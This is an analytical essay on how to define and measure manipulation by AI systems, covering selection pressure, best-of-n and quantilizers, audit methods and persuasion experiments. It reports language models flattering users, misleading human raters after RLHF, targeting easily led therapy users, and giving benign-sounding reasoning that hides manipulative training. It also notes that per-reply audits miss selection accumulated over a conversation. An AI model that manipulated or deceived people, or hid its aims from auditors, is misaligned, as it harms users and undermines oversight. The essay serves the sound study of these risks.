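Suppose a charity asks a language model to write to people who have stopped donating. The model was trained only to predict text, not on readers' reactions. It writes, "We thought you were someone who cared," because such letters often contain lines like that. *AI Deception* quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who expects a much smarter AI to be very good at manipulation "because it would have learned that from us".

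Training optimized the model heavily, but for predicting the next word. If readers became immune to guilt, training on the same letters would still produce the same model. Yet its line may make a reader feel just as guilty, with just as little reason, as one a fundraiser picked from 1,024 candidates. This would be manipulation under a reason-based account that doesn't require intent.

An untrained system that produces a manipulative message by chance is a weaker counterexample. If a program picks letters and spaces at random, the chance that its first thirty characters will be "if you loved me you would stay" is about 1 in 10^43. Someone who mistook this noise for a message might be badly upset, but it seems wrong to say that the program manipulated her, just as it would if the wind had blown the words into sand. Defenders of the optimization account can say that this isn't manipulation.

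Habitual manipulation is harder for defenders of the definition to dismiss. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes philosopher Kate Manne's example of a woman called Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks pay her too little attention. It seems plausible that the presents are a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, and that Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, writes that for some patients with personality disorders, manipulative behavior is "an integral part of their interpersonal style". Klenk attributes such cases to carelessness. People sulk and charm because they are consumed by a need to get what they want, and they may be good at it without planning anything.

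A habit can still be optimized, though. If Joan buys a bigger present whenever the last one didn't get her a phone call, she is adjusting her behavior to its effect, even if she doesn't notice. The difficulty for the optimization account arises if Joan buys the same presents every Christmas no matter how her relatives react.

### Selection that happened earlier

A defender can reply that somebody or something did the optimizing before the message was sent. Joan may have learned as a child that generosity made people feel they owed her attention, and kept up the habit. Fundraisers presumably dropped the letters that raised no money and copied the ones that did. If lines about caring had never worked, the letters wouldn't have contained them, and the language model wouldn't have learned to write them.

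Biologists reason this way about animals. Many harmless hoverflies have the black and yellow stripes of a wasp, so birds that have learned to avoid wasps leave the flies alone too. Natural selection favored the stripes because of their effect on birds, though no hoverfly chose them. A later survey with the same short title as Hinton's source, *AI Deception* (2025), bases its definition of AI deception on signaling theory, which grew out of studies of animals.

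This reply risks making nearly everything manipulative. Babies cry as they do partly because crying made parents respond. The word "please" has presumably survived because it works, and so has the chemistry teacher's best explanation of why ice floats, which she may have learned from her own teacher.

The repaired test no longer counts some of these cases as manipulation. Babies cry more when they need something, and the explanation of why ice floats would not have lasted if ice sank. The charity's line probably would have lasted whether or not readers had anything to feel guilty about, so it still counts. But so does a good deal of politeness. People say "How lovely to see you" whether or not they mean it, and the phrase survives because it pleases the listener. Cohen, who counts much ordinary tact as manipulation, could accept this, but most people would probably conclude that the account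 is too broad.

The reply also makes manipulation depend on remote facts. A second model might write the same line to lapsed donors after learning it from a comic novel, whose author invented it to amuse readers. Nobody ever used the line to raise money. On the historical version of the account, only the first model's letter is manipulative, although both models now work in the same way.

This case resembles the two identical donor appeals, but the argument for treating those differently doesn't apply here. The campaign office would have sent a different message if it had expected that message to get more sign-ups, so its readers were wrong to trust its choice of facts. Neither of these models would change its letter to raise more money. It is more natural to say that both letters are manipulative because they make people feel guilty for no good reason, and that explanation is reason-based.

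Imitation therefore limits how much a designer can achieve by changing a system's score. Carroll and colleagues say that an analysis of incentives has to consider the whole training setup, including the data, not just the objective. A company that stopped rewarding its model for users' reactions would remove one source of manipulation, but the model could still send guilt-inducing letters unless the company also filtered the training data or checked what the model wrote.

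## Measuring the optimization behind a text

Optimization pressure is fairly easy to calculate for a known process, at least when the process is simple. The campaign office in the organ donation example could say exactly how hard it searched, because it knows how many drafts it wrote. A resident who receives the letter would have to infer the optimization pressure from the text alone, which is much harder.

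### Counting drafts in bits

*Bits of selection* are the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates considered for each one kept. Choosing the better of two drafts is 1 bit, the best of four is 2 bits, and the best of 1,024 is 10 bits. The Behavioural Insights Team applied 3 bits when it compared eight donor pages, and the insurance company that tried ten chatbots and kept one applied about 3.3.

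*Measuring Optimization Power* uses the same unit for a slightly different quantity. Yudkowsky measures the share of all possible outcomes that would be at least as good, by the optimizer's own standard, as the one it achieved. If the share is one in a million, the outcome has 19.9 bits of optimization. The volunteer's letter and the office's letter get the same number of bits when ranked by predicted sign-ups, because they are the same letter and the measure depends only on the result.

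A commenter on the essay distinguishes optimization *power*, which an observer sees in the result, from optimization *effort* or *pressure*, which depends on the search that produced the result. The optimization account defines manipulation by pressure, so applying it requires knowing how many drafts there were.

### How far selection moves the messages

The *base distribution* gives the probability that a writer or model would produce each message if nobody selected messages for their effect. Selection makes some messages more likely and others less likely, and *KL divergence* measures the size of this shift. To calculate it, we divide each message's probability after selection by its probability before, take the logarithm, and average the results, weighting each message by its probability after selection.

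For best-of-n, this comes to

KL divergence = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The formula follows from ranking each possible draft by the share of base drafts that score below it, a number *u* between 0 and 1. A single draft is equally likely to have any rank. The best of *n* drafts ranks below *u* only if all *n* do, and the probability of that is *u*ⁿ. Selection therefore makes a draft of rank *u* *n* × *u*ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. The logarithm of that ratio is ln *n* + (*n* − 1) ln *u*. Since ln *u* averages −1/*n* for the winning draft, the logarithm averages ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is the formula.

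For 1,024 drafts, the KL divergence is 6.93 − 1.00 = 5.93 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), or 8.6 bits. It is less than 10 bits because only the very best drafts become 1,024 times as likely. A draft that beats exactly 99% of the others becomes nearly 30 times less likely than before, because at least one of the 1,024 drafts is almost always better.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that this formula, which many researchers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In the paper's example, a model has two equally likely outputs. Selecting the best of *n* samples can at most make the better output certain, which is a shift of 1 bit, but the formula keeps growing with *n*. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same draft twice, which is probably true of 100-word letters. *Information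 Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves the same bound more generally.

KL divergence doesn't depend on the content of the messages. It would still be about 8.6 bits if the office's drafts differed only in punctuation.

### A limit on rare messages

If we know the number of drafts, we can also calculate an upper bound on how often selection will produce something bad. Suppose that one draft in 100,000 describes a child's death in gruesome detail to frighten the reader. The office can mail such a letter only if one appears among its 1,024 drafts. The probability of that is at most 1,024/100,000, or about 1%, even if the prediction program ranks gruesome letters above everything else.

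In general, best-of-n can't make any kind of message more than *n* times as likely. The exact best-of-n probabilities, which Beirami and colleagues derive and *BOND* (2024) extends to drafts with tied scores, imply the same limit for each individual message. The limit is reassuring only for messages that are rare to begin with:

| How common the kind of message is among base drafts | Highest possible chance that best-of-1,024 sends one |
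|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% |

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed designing AI systems around a similar limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her *quantilizer*, which ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected score and picks one at random from the top few percent. The base distribution might be the actions a human would take, weighted by their likelihood.

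If a quantilizer picks from the top 10% of actions, each action is at most 10 times as likely as under the base distribution. The expected harm is therefore also at most 10 times as high, even for harms the designers forgot to include in the score. If it picks from the top 1%, the limit is 100 times. Taylor showed that quantilizers achieve the highest expected score of any strategy that guarantees the same limit on harm.

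A quantilizer that picked from the top 1 in 1,024 appeals would apply exactly 10 bits of selection. Best-of-1,024 selects a little less strictly, since the appeal it picks falls in that top group only about 63% of the time. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* recommends best-of-n as a simpler method that is almost as good.

Both methods depend on a base distribution that rarely does harm. *when to use quantilization* defends this assumption by arguing that a person teaching an AI may forget to penalize some failures, but should not forget the ones they often commit themselves. The assumption seems less safe for persuasion, where many writers use guilt without thinking of it as a failure. If one fundraising letter in a hundred makes readers feel guilty for no good reason, a 10-bit search can pick such a letter almost every time.

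Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and a conversation raises a similar problem. A chatbot that always sends the best of four candidates applies only 2 bits of selection per reply. Over ten replies, this adds up to 20 bits, enough in principle to make a one-in-a-million kind of conversation common. An auditor who examined each reply separately would see very little selection.

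### What the count leaves out

Ten bits of selection can produce very different messages depending on the base distribution. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which reviews several proposed measures, assumes a default distribution, such as what would happen if the agent did nothing. *How to measure optimisation power* objects to Yudkowsky's definition partly because it is unclear what "a million random tries" means. If the office asks its model for plain factual letters, the best of 1,024 drafts may still be restrained. If it asks for letters in the style of the most successful fundraisers, every draft may push harder than that letter, even before selection.

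The effect of selection also depends on the accuracy of the score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) models draft quality as a bell curve and finds that the best of *n* drafts is expected to exceed the average by at most √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations. For 1,024 drafts, or 10 bits of selection, the expected lead is about 3.2 standard deviations. Doubling the selection to 20 bits takes about a million drafts and raises the lead only to about 4.9.

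These figures assume that the office can identify the best draft. If its predictions correlate at only 0.3 with the letters' real effects, the top-scoring draft of 1,024 will beat the average draft by about 1 standard deviation instead of 3.2. The office has searched just as hard, but much of its effort has gone into finding letters the program overrates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that producing more candidates can make it easier to find ones that exploit errors in the score. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) shows that when good outputs are rare, drawing more samples can raise the chance of selecting a bad output wrongly scored as acceptable.

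We also need to know what the office scored. Choosing the letter with the fewest spelling mistakes out of 1,024 is 10 bits of selection, but almost none of it is pressure toward a particular decision about donation. Many scores fall in between. If warm letters get more sign-ups, selecting for warmth would put some pressure on the decision even if the office never measured sign-ups.

An experienced writer who tries out wordings in her head leaves no drafts to count. *Measuring Optimization Power* discusses a similar problem with the chess computer Deep Blue. From its programmers' point of view, they optimized once, when they wrote the program, but at the level of the program itself, the search starts again with every game.

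A count of drafts also doesn't include selection during training. Suppose training on human ratings makes guilt-inducing letters 100 times as common, from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. If the office then takes the best of 1,024 letters from the trained model, it may report 10 bits of selection, although training had already moved the model toward guilt-inducing letters by log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. The chance that the chosen letter is guilt-inducing is at most 64% based on the trained model's rate, but someone who used the original model's rate would calculate a limit of 1%.

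A developer can estimate how far training has moved a model from its starting point by measuring the KL divergence between the two. Many training methods subtract a penalty for this divergence from the model's score, so the developer may already be tracking it. But it reflects every change that training made, including better grammar and more accurate answers, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from selecting for users' reactions.

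### What a single letter can reveal

The resident, who has only the letter, has to judge how much more likely the office was to send it than the volunteer was. Suppose she somehow knows the base distribution, can rank every possible draft by predicted sign-ups, and knows that the letter is either a single draft or the best of 1,024.

| The letter's rank among possible drafts | Chance if it is a single draft | Chance if it is the best of 1,024 |
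|---|---|---|
| In the top 0.1% | 0.1% | 64% |
| In the top 1% but not the top 0.1% | 0.9% | 36% |
| In the top 10% but not the top 1% | 9% | 0.003% |

A letter in the top 0.1% is about 640 times as likely to come from the office's process. A letter in the bottom row beats at least 90% of drafts, but it is strong evidence that the office didn't produce it, because the office would have found a better one. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay makes the general point that a result can be too good to have come from chance but not good enough to have come from the optimizer we have in mind.

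Even with all this knowledge, she could not be certain. Best-of-1,024 selection makes any given letter at most 1,024 times as likely, so a single letter can favor that explanation by at most 1,024 to 1. If there were a thousand volunteers for every campaign office, a letter in the top 0.1% would still be more likely to come from a volunteer. The two towns in the original example also received identical letters, so the letter provides the same evidence about its origin in both towns, and in one of them that evidence is misleading.

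In practice, the resident doesn't know the score or the base distribution. A letter that looks unusually effective might come from a large search, a gifted writer, a lucky first draft or a model that imitates successful letters.

Many messages from one source can reveal much more than a single message. KL divergence is the average strength of the evidence a selected message provides that it was selected. For best-of-four, this is only 0.9 bits per message, but a hundred independent messages would provide about 92 bits, enough for an auditor who knew what to look for to be practically certain that the messages were selected.

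### Changing the reader

Researchers can get more evidence by giving a system different readers and observing whether its messages and the readers' responses change. If the system changes its messages in whatever way keeps the response the same, it is probably steering readers toward that response. This test applies Flint's idea that an optimizing system reaches the same end state despite disturbances. The formal tests of intent use a similar comparison.

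Suppose that after reading a standard letter, 20% of people with religious doubts would join the donor register, as would 40% of people who distrust doctors and 60% of people who had never got round to joining. When a chatbot talks to similar people instead, the figures are 58%, 60% and 62%. The chatbot has adapted to each group and nearly removed the differences between them.

An honest adviser could produce the same figures if most of the doubts rested on factual mistakes. The auditor should therefore vary the facts of the case as well as the reader. For example, she could include people who have little reason to join the local register because they are about to move abroad permanently. If the chatbot persuades 60% of them too, correcting mistakes is no longer a good explanation for its success.

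Williams and colleagues made this kind of comparison by giving their therapy chatbot two prompts that differed only in the user's character traits. The chatbot encouraged the harmful habit when the traits suggested that the user was easily led, but not when they suggested independence. A human therapist would also treat these users differently, but would presumably be more careful with the easily led one.

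Standard tests missed this behavior. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the trained model's scores on benchmarks for flattery and toxic language were no different from the original model's. The questions in those benchmarks probably didn't contain the cues that triggered the behavior. A varied-reader test has the same weakness, because it works only if the auditor happens to vary a trait that the system responds to.

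*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) turns such comparisons into a number by measuring how well we can predict a system's choices if we suppose it is pursuing a given goal with some level of skill. Imagine a chatbot that can open each conversation with facts or guilt, where guilt gets more sign-ups from half of the readers and facts from the other half. If it picks the more effective opening 90% of the time, supposing that its goal is sign-ups improves our predictions by about 0.53 bits per conversation. If it always opens with facts, the improvement is zero.

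A chatbot might also choose badly because it can't tell which opening will work. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates effort from ability by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve by using its abilities fully. The paper tests models on tasks with toy blocks, but the method could be adapted to persuasion. If the chatbot can identify the more effective opening 90% of the time when asked, but chooses it only 50% of the time when giving advice, it isn't using that ability to get sign-ups.

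Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One reason is that the same behavior fits many goals. A mouse that heads for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, a chatbot that picks the more effective opening may be pursuing sign-ups, longer conversations or a friendly reaction. Another reason is that in some situations, behavior gives no evidence about goals. If every direction leads the mouse into the same black hole, choosing at random looks the same as choosing well. Likewise, if a reader will register whatever anyone tells her, her registering doesn't show whether a message was optimized to make her do so.

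Another objection is that these measures of optimization treat the system's surroundings as passive. But a user may guess that the chatbot is optimizing for something and answer strategically, and the chatbot may anticipate this. Calculating each side's best response to the other quickly becomes impractical.

These objections seem more damaging to a universal measure than to a specific test. An auditor can test a chatbot without knowing everything it is optimized for. She can find readers for whom an opening that uses guilt gets more sign-ups but leaves them understanding less, and see which opening the chatbot gives them. Her result would still depend on which goals she thought to compare. She would also need access to the process that produces the message. A printed letter is the same for every reader, so to test the campaign office she would have to get it to repeat its search with a different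 town as the audience.

### Comparing a system with its starting point

An auditor can also compare a system's messages with those of the model it was built from. Beirami and colleagues show that a best-of-n message beats a fresh draft from the base distribution at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time. If a company used best-of-n and its messages beat the base model's on predicted sign-ups 80% of the time, it must have chosen from at least four drafts, which is 2 bits of selection. Other methods can win as often with less selection. For example, a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 40% of drafts also wins 80% of the time, but applies only about 1.3 bits. The win rate is therefore only a rough measure of selection if the auditor doesn't know the company's method. It can still reveal a shift toward sign-ups, whether the shift came from training, prompting or rejecting many drafts.

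Win rates become even less informative as selection gets stronger. Best-of-1,024 should win about 99.9% of comparisons and best-of-512 about 99.8%, and it takes thousands of comparisons to tell them apart. Checking for rare kinds of message is harder still. If one base draft in 100,000 is gruesome, the auditor would have to read several hundred thousand to estimate the rate reliably.

A high win rate also doesn't show that the company was selecting for sign-ups. Its messages might do better because they are clearer. The auditor could test this by asking readers of both sets of messages what they had learned about donation. If the company's messages won 80% of the time on sign-ups but only half the time on understanding, clarity would be a poor explanation. She would still need a suitable base model. If the company started from a model that another developer had already trained on users' ratings,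 a comparison with that model would not measure the effect of the earlier training.

### Looking at the process itself

Anyone with a company's records of how it made its choices could answer many of these questions directly. The campaign office's files would show 1,024 drafts and a column of predicted sign-ups. The insurance company's files would show ten chatbots and their sales, which nobody could discover from the conversations of the one chatbot it kept.

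The records need to cover more than the score used in training. Carroll and colleagues point out that companies repeatedly retrain and adjust their recommenders. Even if each version optimizes only for the next click, keeping the versions that make the most money may select for slower ways of changing users. An auditor could not detect this selection from the reward function alone.

Outsiders seldom get such access. Carroll and colleagues note that most large platforms keep their recommenders secret, partly to stop people from gaming them, and that a company would hurt itself by providing evidence of manipulation. In 2023, Twitter published parts of its recommendation algorithm but not its model weights, which Carroll and colleagues considered the most important part for this purpose.

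A model's written reasoning is another possible source of evidence. Williams and colleagues had their trained therapy model write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning was often openly manipulative, but it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. An auditor who took it at face value might conclude that the model was misguided but well-meaning, when training had rewarded it for good ratings. Williams and colleagues also caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

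Researchers have also tried to detect goal-directedness in a model's internal activity. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) worked mainly with small simulated environments. They trained classifiers, according to Rajcic and Søgaard, to distinguish the activity of systems with frequent rewards from that of systems with *sparse* rewards, which come only at rare moments, such as when a task is completed. Xu and Rivera treat sparse rewards as a sign of goal-directedness. Even if they are right, such a classifier would show only that a system is pursuing some goal, not that the goal is getting a user's signature. It would also detect no goal-directedness in the campaign office's model, because the model only writes drafts and the office selects among them afterward.

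### Why tactic detectors measure something else

The most common tools for finding manipulation check the text for a list of tactics. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chat interface that checks an AI's messages for 17 of them, including flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) uses language models to look for six broad approaches, such as attacking someone's reputation, oversimplifying or distracting the reader.

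These tools measure a text's content, which may not reflect how hard the text was optimized. A detector would probably pass the office's factual letter despite the 1,024 drafts behind it. It might well flag the father's remark to his daughter that Grandma would cry, though he said the first thing that came to mind.

Akbulut and colleagues provide some evidence of this gap. They gave a model a hidden goal, such as getting people to support a policy, and had a second model check its replies for eight cues, including appeals to fear and false urgency. The second model found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the first was told to use such cues, and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal and told not to deceive. The first model's goal was to change people's minds in both conditions, so the check mostly detected which methods it had been told to use.

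Detectors also misjudge content. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) tested a classifier on sound arguments that had the same form as common fallacies. Quoting a transplant surgeon about transplants, for example, resembles an improper appeal to authority. The classifier wrongly flagged 30 of 53 arguments that human judges had confirmed were valid. Such a classifier could also flag an honest donor letter that cited experts and described real suffering.

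People don't always agree about tactics either. In *When Agents Persuade* (2026), annotators agreed closely on whether a news article was propaganda. But the paper reports that annotators of an earlier dataset, which it used to train its detector, at first agreed poorly about which phrases used which technique. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), pairs of annotators checked a program's labels for persuasion techniques and gave the same verdict 75% of the time. Chance alone would have produced almost as much agreement, because the annotators accepted most of the labels.

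The detectors are still useful. They examine content, which matters on a reason-based account of manipulation, and participants who saw Smith and colleagues' warnings moved much less toward the AI's hidden goal. A detector can also help an auditor measure selection by comparing how a chatbot treats different users. A chatbot that appeals to guilt in 5% of its conversations may have learned this by imitating novels. But if the rate is 1% for most users and 40% for those who have mentioned feeling guilty, and the model it was built from shows no such difference, imitation is a much less likely explanation.

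## Experiments on what stronger optimization does to messages and people

If the campaign office had mailed the best of a million organ donation appeals instead of the best of 1,024, it would have doubled its bits of selection. The winning letter might have contained more falsehoods or appealed more strongly to readers' guilt, or it might only have been better written. All of these count as more manipulation under the optimization account, while only the falsehoods and the guilt would be objectionable under most reason-based accounts. Several experiments provide evidence about which of these changes occurs, though few varied only the amount of selection.

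### Choosing the most persuasive reply

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the experiment that comes closest to the office's search. Across three studies, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

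Some of the chatbots also used a *reward model*, a separate program trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies in one study and 20 in another, and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is 3.6 or 4.3 bits of selection per reply, or about 25 or 30 bits over an average conversation of seven turns.

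In two open Llama models, this selection raised persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The chatbots also made 1.15 more factual claims per conversation. The smaller model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model.

Selection had less effect on the commercial models. It had no detectable effect on their persuasiveness in one study and added 0.80 points in another. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which would give the reward model less variety to choose from.

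This is probably the best evidence on selection itself, because each chatbot was tested with and without the reward model while its underlying model and instructions stayed the same. It also suggests roughly what a larger search might do. If the quality of drafts follows a bell curve, the best of 12 should be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average draft, and the best of 1,024 about 3.2. A search as large as the office's might therefore double both the gain in persuasion and the loss of accuracy, if the reward model scored extreme replies as reliably as ordinary ones.

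The loss of accuracy doesn't show that falsehoods made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims was 2.51 percentage points higher than when they told it to use facts and evidence, but it was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, chatbots that made more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers took the total number of claims into account. The falsehoods look more like a by-product, perhaps because a model that keeps adding facts starts to run out of accurate ones. Klenk's term "careless influence" fits this well, because the procedure used a reward model to select replies for their effect and didn't check whether they were true.

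Selecting for effect doesn't always reduce accuracy. In another condition, the researchers trained the Llama models to imitate 9,270 conversations selected for being highly persuasive. This training increased the accuracy of the models' claims by 4.89 percentage points but did not make the models significantly more persuasive. A possible reason is that many of the conversations came from GPT-4o, so the Llama models were also copying the habits of a more capable model.

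Changing the instructions had a comparable effect on persuasion and sometimes a much larger one on accuracy. Chatbots told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. But under the facts-and-evidence instruction, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, down from 78% under the other instructions. Tailoring messages to what the chatbot knew about each person added less than half a point on average. Two strategies from persuasion research, recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's own experiences, did worse than simply telling the chatbot to be persuasive.

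These results give little support to the idea that the most effective messages target a person's weak spot, but they don't rule it out for selected replies. The main measures of content were the number and accuracy of claims, so they would not have shown whether a reward model had learned to favor replies that appeal to guilt.

### Training on an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write messages that a simulated audience would prefer. The messages were sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote competing drafts, and another language model played 20 people with different backgrounds who chose between them. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the draft that most of the audience preferred. In the version of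 the method that usually worked better, the writing model also learned to predict what the audience would think of each draft.

They used 1,024 items of each kind for training and another 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o checked the test messages against the original product description, biography or article. The results for the version that also predicted the audience's thoughts were:

| Task and model | Comparisons won against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
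|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one case, the trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. The models had instructions to stay truthful. Training also raised the share of campaign statements that set "the people" against an enemy, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

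El and Zou's numbers support a weaker conclusion than the one they draw, which is that optimizing for an audience consistently makes models less trustworthy. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% on social media, while Llama's rate on the same task fell. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 in 1,024 to 13, which could easily be chance. El and Zou ran the check three times and got similar results, which shows that GPT-4o judged the same messages consistently but not that the difference would appear with other products.

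Misleading sales pitches from Qwen became slightly more common after training, although the audience barely preferred the trained model. If the increase is real, it may have come from training the model on its own writing rather than from the audience's choices. El and Zou mainly compare trained models with untrained ones. A better control would be a model trained on a randomly chosen draft from each pair, because the two trained models would differ only in whether the audience's preference determined the choice of drafts.

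The optimization pressure was also fairly weak, at 1 bit per choice. A sender who picked the better of two drafts could win up to 67% of comparisons with a new draft, but none of the trained models won more than 57.5%. The gain carried over to real people in the one case El and Zou tested, where participants preferred the trained Llama's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons.

Two studies from 2024 had already found clearer harm from training on approval. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot, which singled out easily led users, is one of the plainest examples of optimization exploiting a weakness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues gave people only a few minutes per question to judge a model's answers from before and after it was trained on human approval. Training did not make the answers correct more often, but people accepted wrong answers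 more often, by 24 percentage points on a reading task and 18 on a programming task.

A similar problem occurred in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, in a product that OpenAI said 500 million people used each week. The update added a reward for users' thumbs-up ratings, along with other changes such as better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

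OpenAI relied on users' reactions again in deciding whether to release the model. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery, and it launched the model because of users' positive signals. The trial was poorly suited to catching the fault because it measured whether users were pleased, which is what training had rewarded.

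OpenAI's account has no figures for how heavily it weighted the ratings or how much more often the model flattered people afterward. The episode is good evidence that training on approval can go wrong outside the laboratory, but without those figures it can't show how the harm grows as optimization gets stronger. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two slightly earlier versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025. The newer one was 3.50 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 percentage points lower. They could not see how OpenAI's training had changed between the two versions, so users' ratings may have had nothing to do with these differences.

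### Whether manipulative tactics change more minds

If strong optimization worked mainly by exploiting people's weaknesses, we would expect messages with more manipulative tactics to have more effect. A Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues tested something close to this. People in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side, and the rest read cards with one-sided arguments. The researchers told Gemini either to use manipulative tactics or to pursue the same goal without deceiving anyone.

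On public policy, telling the chatbot to use tactics made them far more common but did not significantly change the results. Both versions of the chatbot changed more minds than the cards did and got more people to agree to sign a petition. In the other subjects, the tactics sometimes made the chatbot more persuasive. People became more confident in an investment they already leaned toward, and more people switched to the supplement Gemini recommended.

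People were less likely to move toward Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to when it disparaged some group or made them doubt their surroundings. These correlations are exploratory, and the researchers didn't assign individual tactics at random. Gemini may have used guilt mostly on people who were already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it was.

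In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues tried to predict a conversation's effect from its text. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. In some conversations, the model had a hidden aim that was either beneficial or harmful (for example, making the user depend on it). Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

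The researchers then applied methods from four earlier projects on detecting manipulation or unethical persuasion. Most of the resulting scores had almost no relationship with how far people's beliefs moved. The exception was an overall rating of persuasiveness, which had a correlation of only 0.14. Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict the change directly. Their predictions had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the real changes, and the best model was off by about 14 points on average. Information about the participant's personality and background didn't consistently improve the predictions.

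A program that predicts belief change could help an auditor find conversations that deserve a closer look, but it would also give a sender what they need to optimize messages. If a campaign's score correlated at 0.46 with the real effects of its drafts, the highest-scoring of 1,024 drafts would beat the average draft by about 1.5 standard deviations. The real figure would probably be lower, because Shen and colleagues' models predicted differences between people who had finished different conversations. A sender who knows which person is more open to change still doesn't know which of two letters would work better on that person.

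A much smaller study did vary how strongly a program had optimized its messages. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) used a program that rewrote text to make it more manipulative, with penalties for changing its meaning or making it sound unnatural. Each of 120 participants completed 12 tasks with neutral messages and with messages at low, medium or high intensity. The researchers combined compliance, badly calibrated trust and emotional reactions into an index from 0 to 1. The index averaged 0.58 for appeals to authority and 0.22 for neutral messages, and it rose with intensity for every tactic.

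This does not necessarily conflict with the DeepMind results, because an index that includes emotional reactions can rise without people making different decisions. The study is also weak evidence. It reports the correlation between intensity and the index as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another, apparently for the same relationship. The researchers also chose the tactics in advance, so they could not learn whether a program searching freely for compliance would have ended up using appeals to authority, good arguments or something else.

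### Length and speed

A message can have a large effect simply because there is a lot of it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well chatbots and several groups of people changed opinions on UK policies. The most skilled group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the chatbots moved them 4.6 points further.

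Forty-three of the debaters returned for a second study after practicing with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They made about 50% more factual claims than before, but they didn't become significantly more persuasive. The AI's replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0.

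The limits reduced the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across groups of people and versions of the AI, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' suspicion that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05.

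The experiment varied how much the AI could say and how fast, but not how many drafts it chose from, so it can't show the effect of selection. It does show that a large effect is poor evidence of optimization pressure, because a sender with a fast writer and no interest in testing replies could outdo one who carefully chose among short messages.

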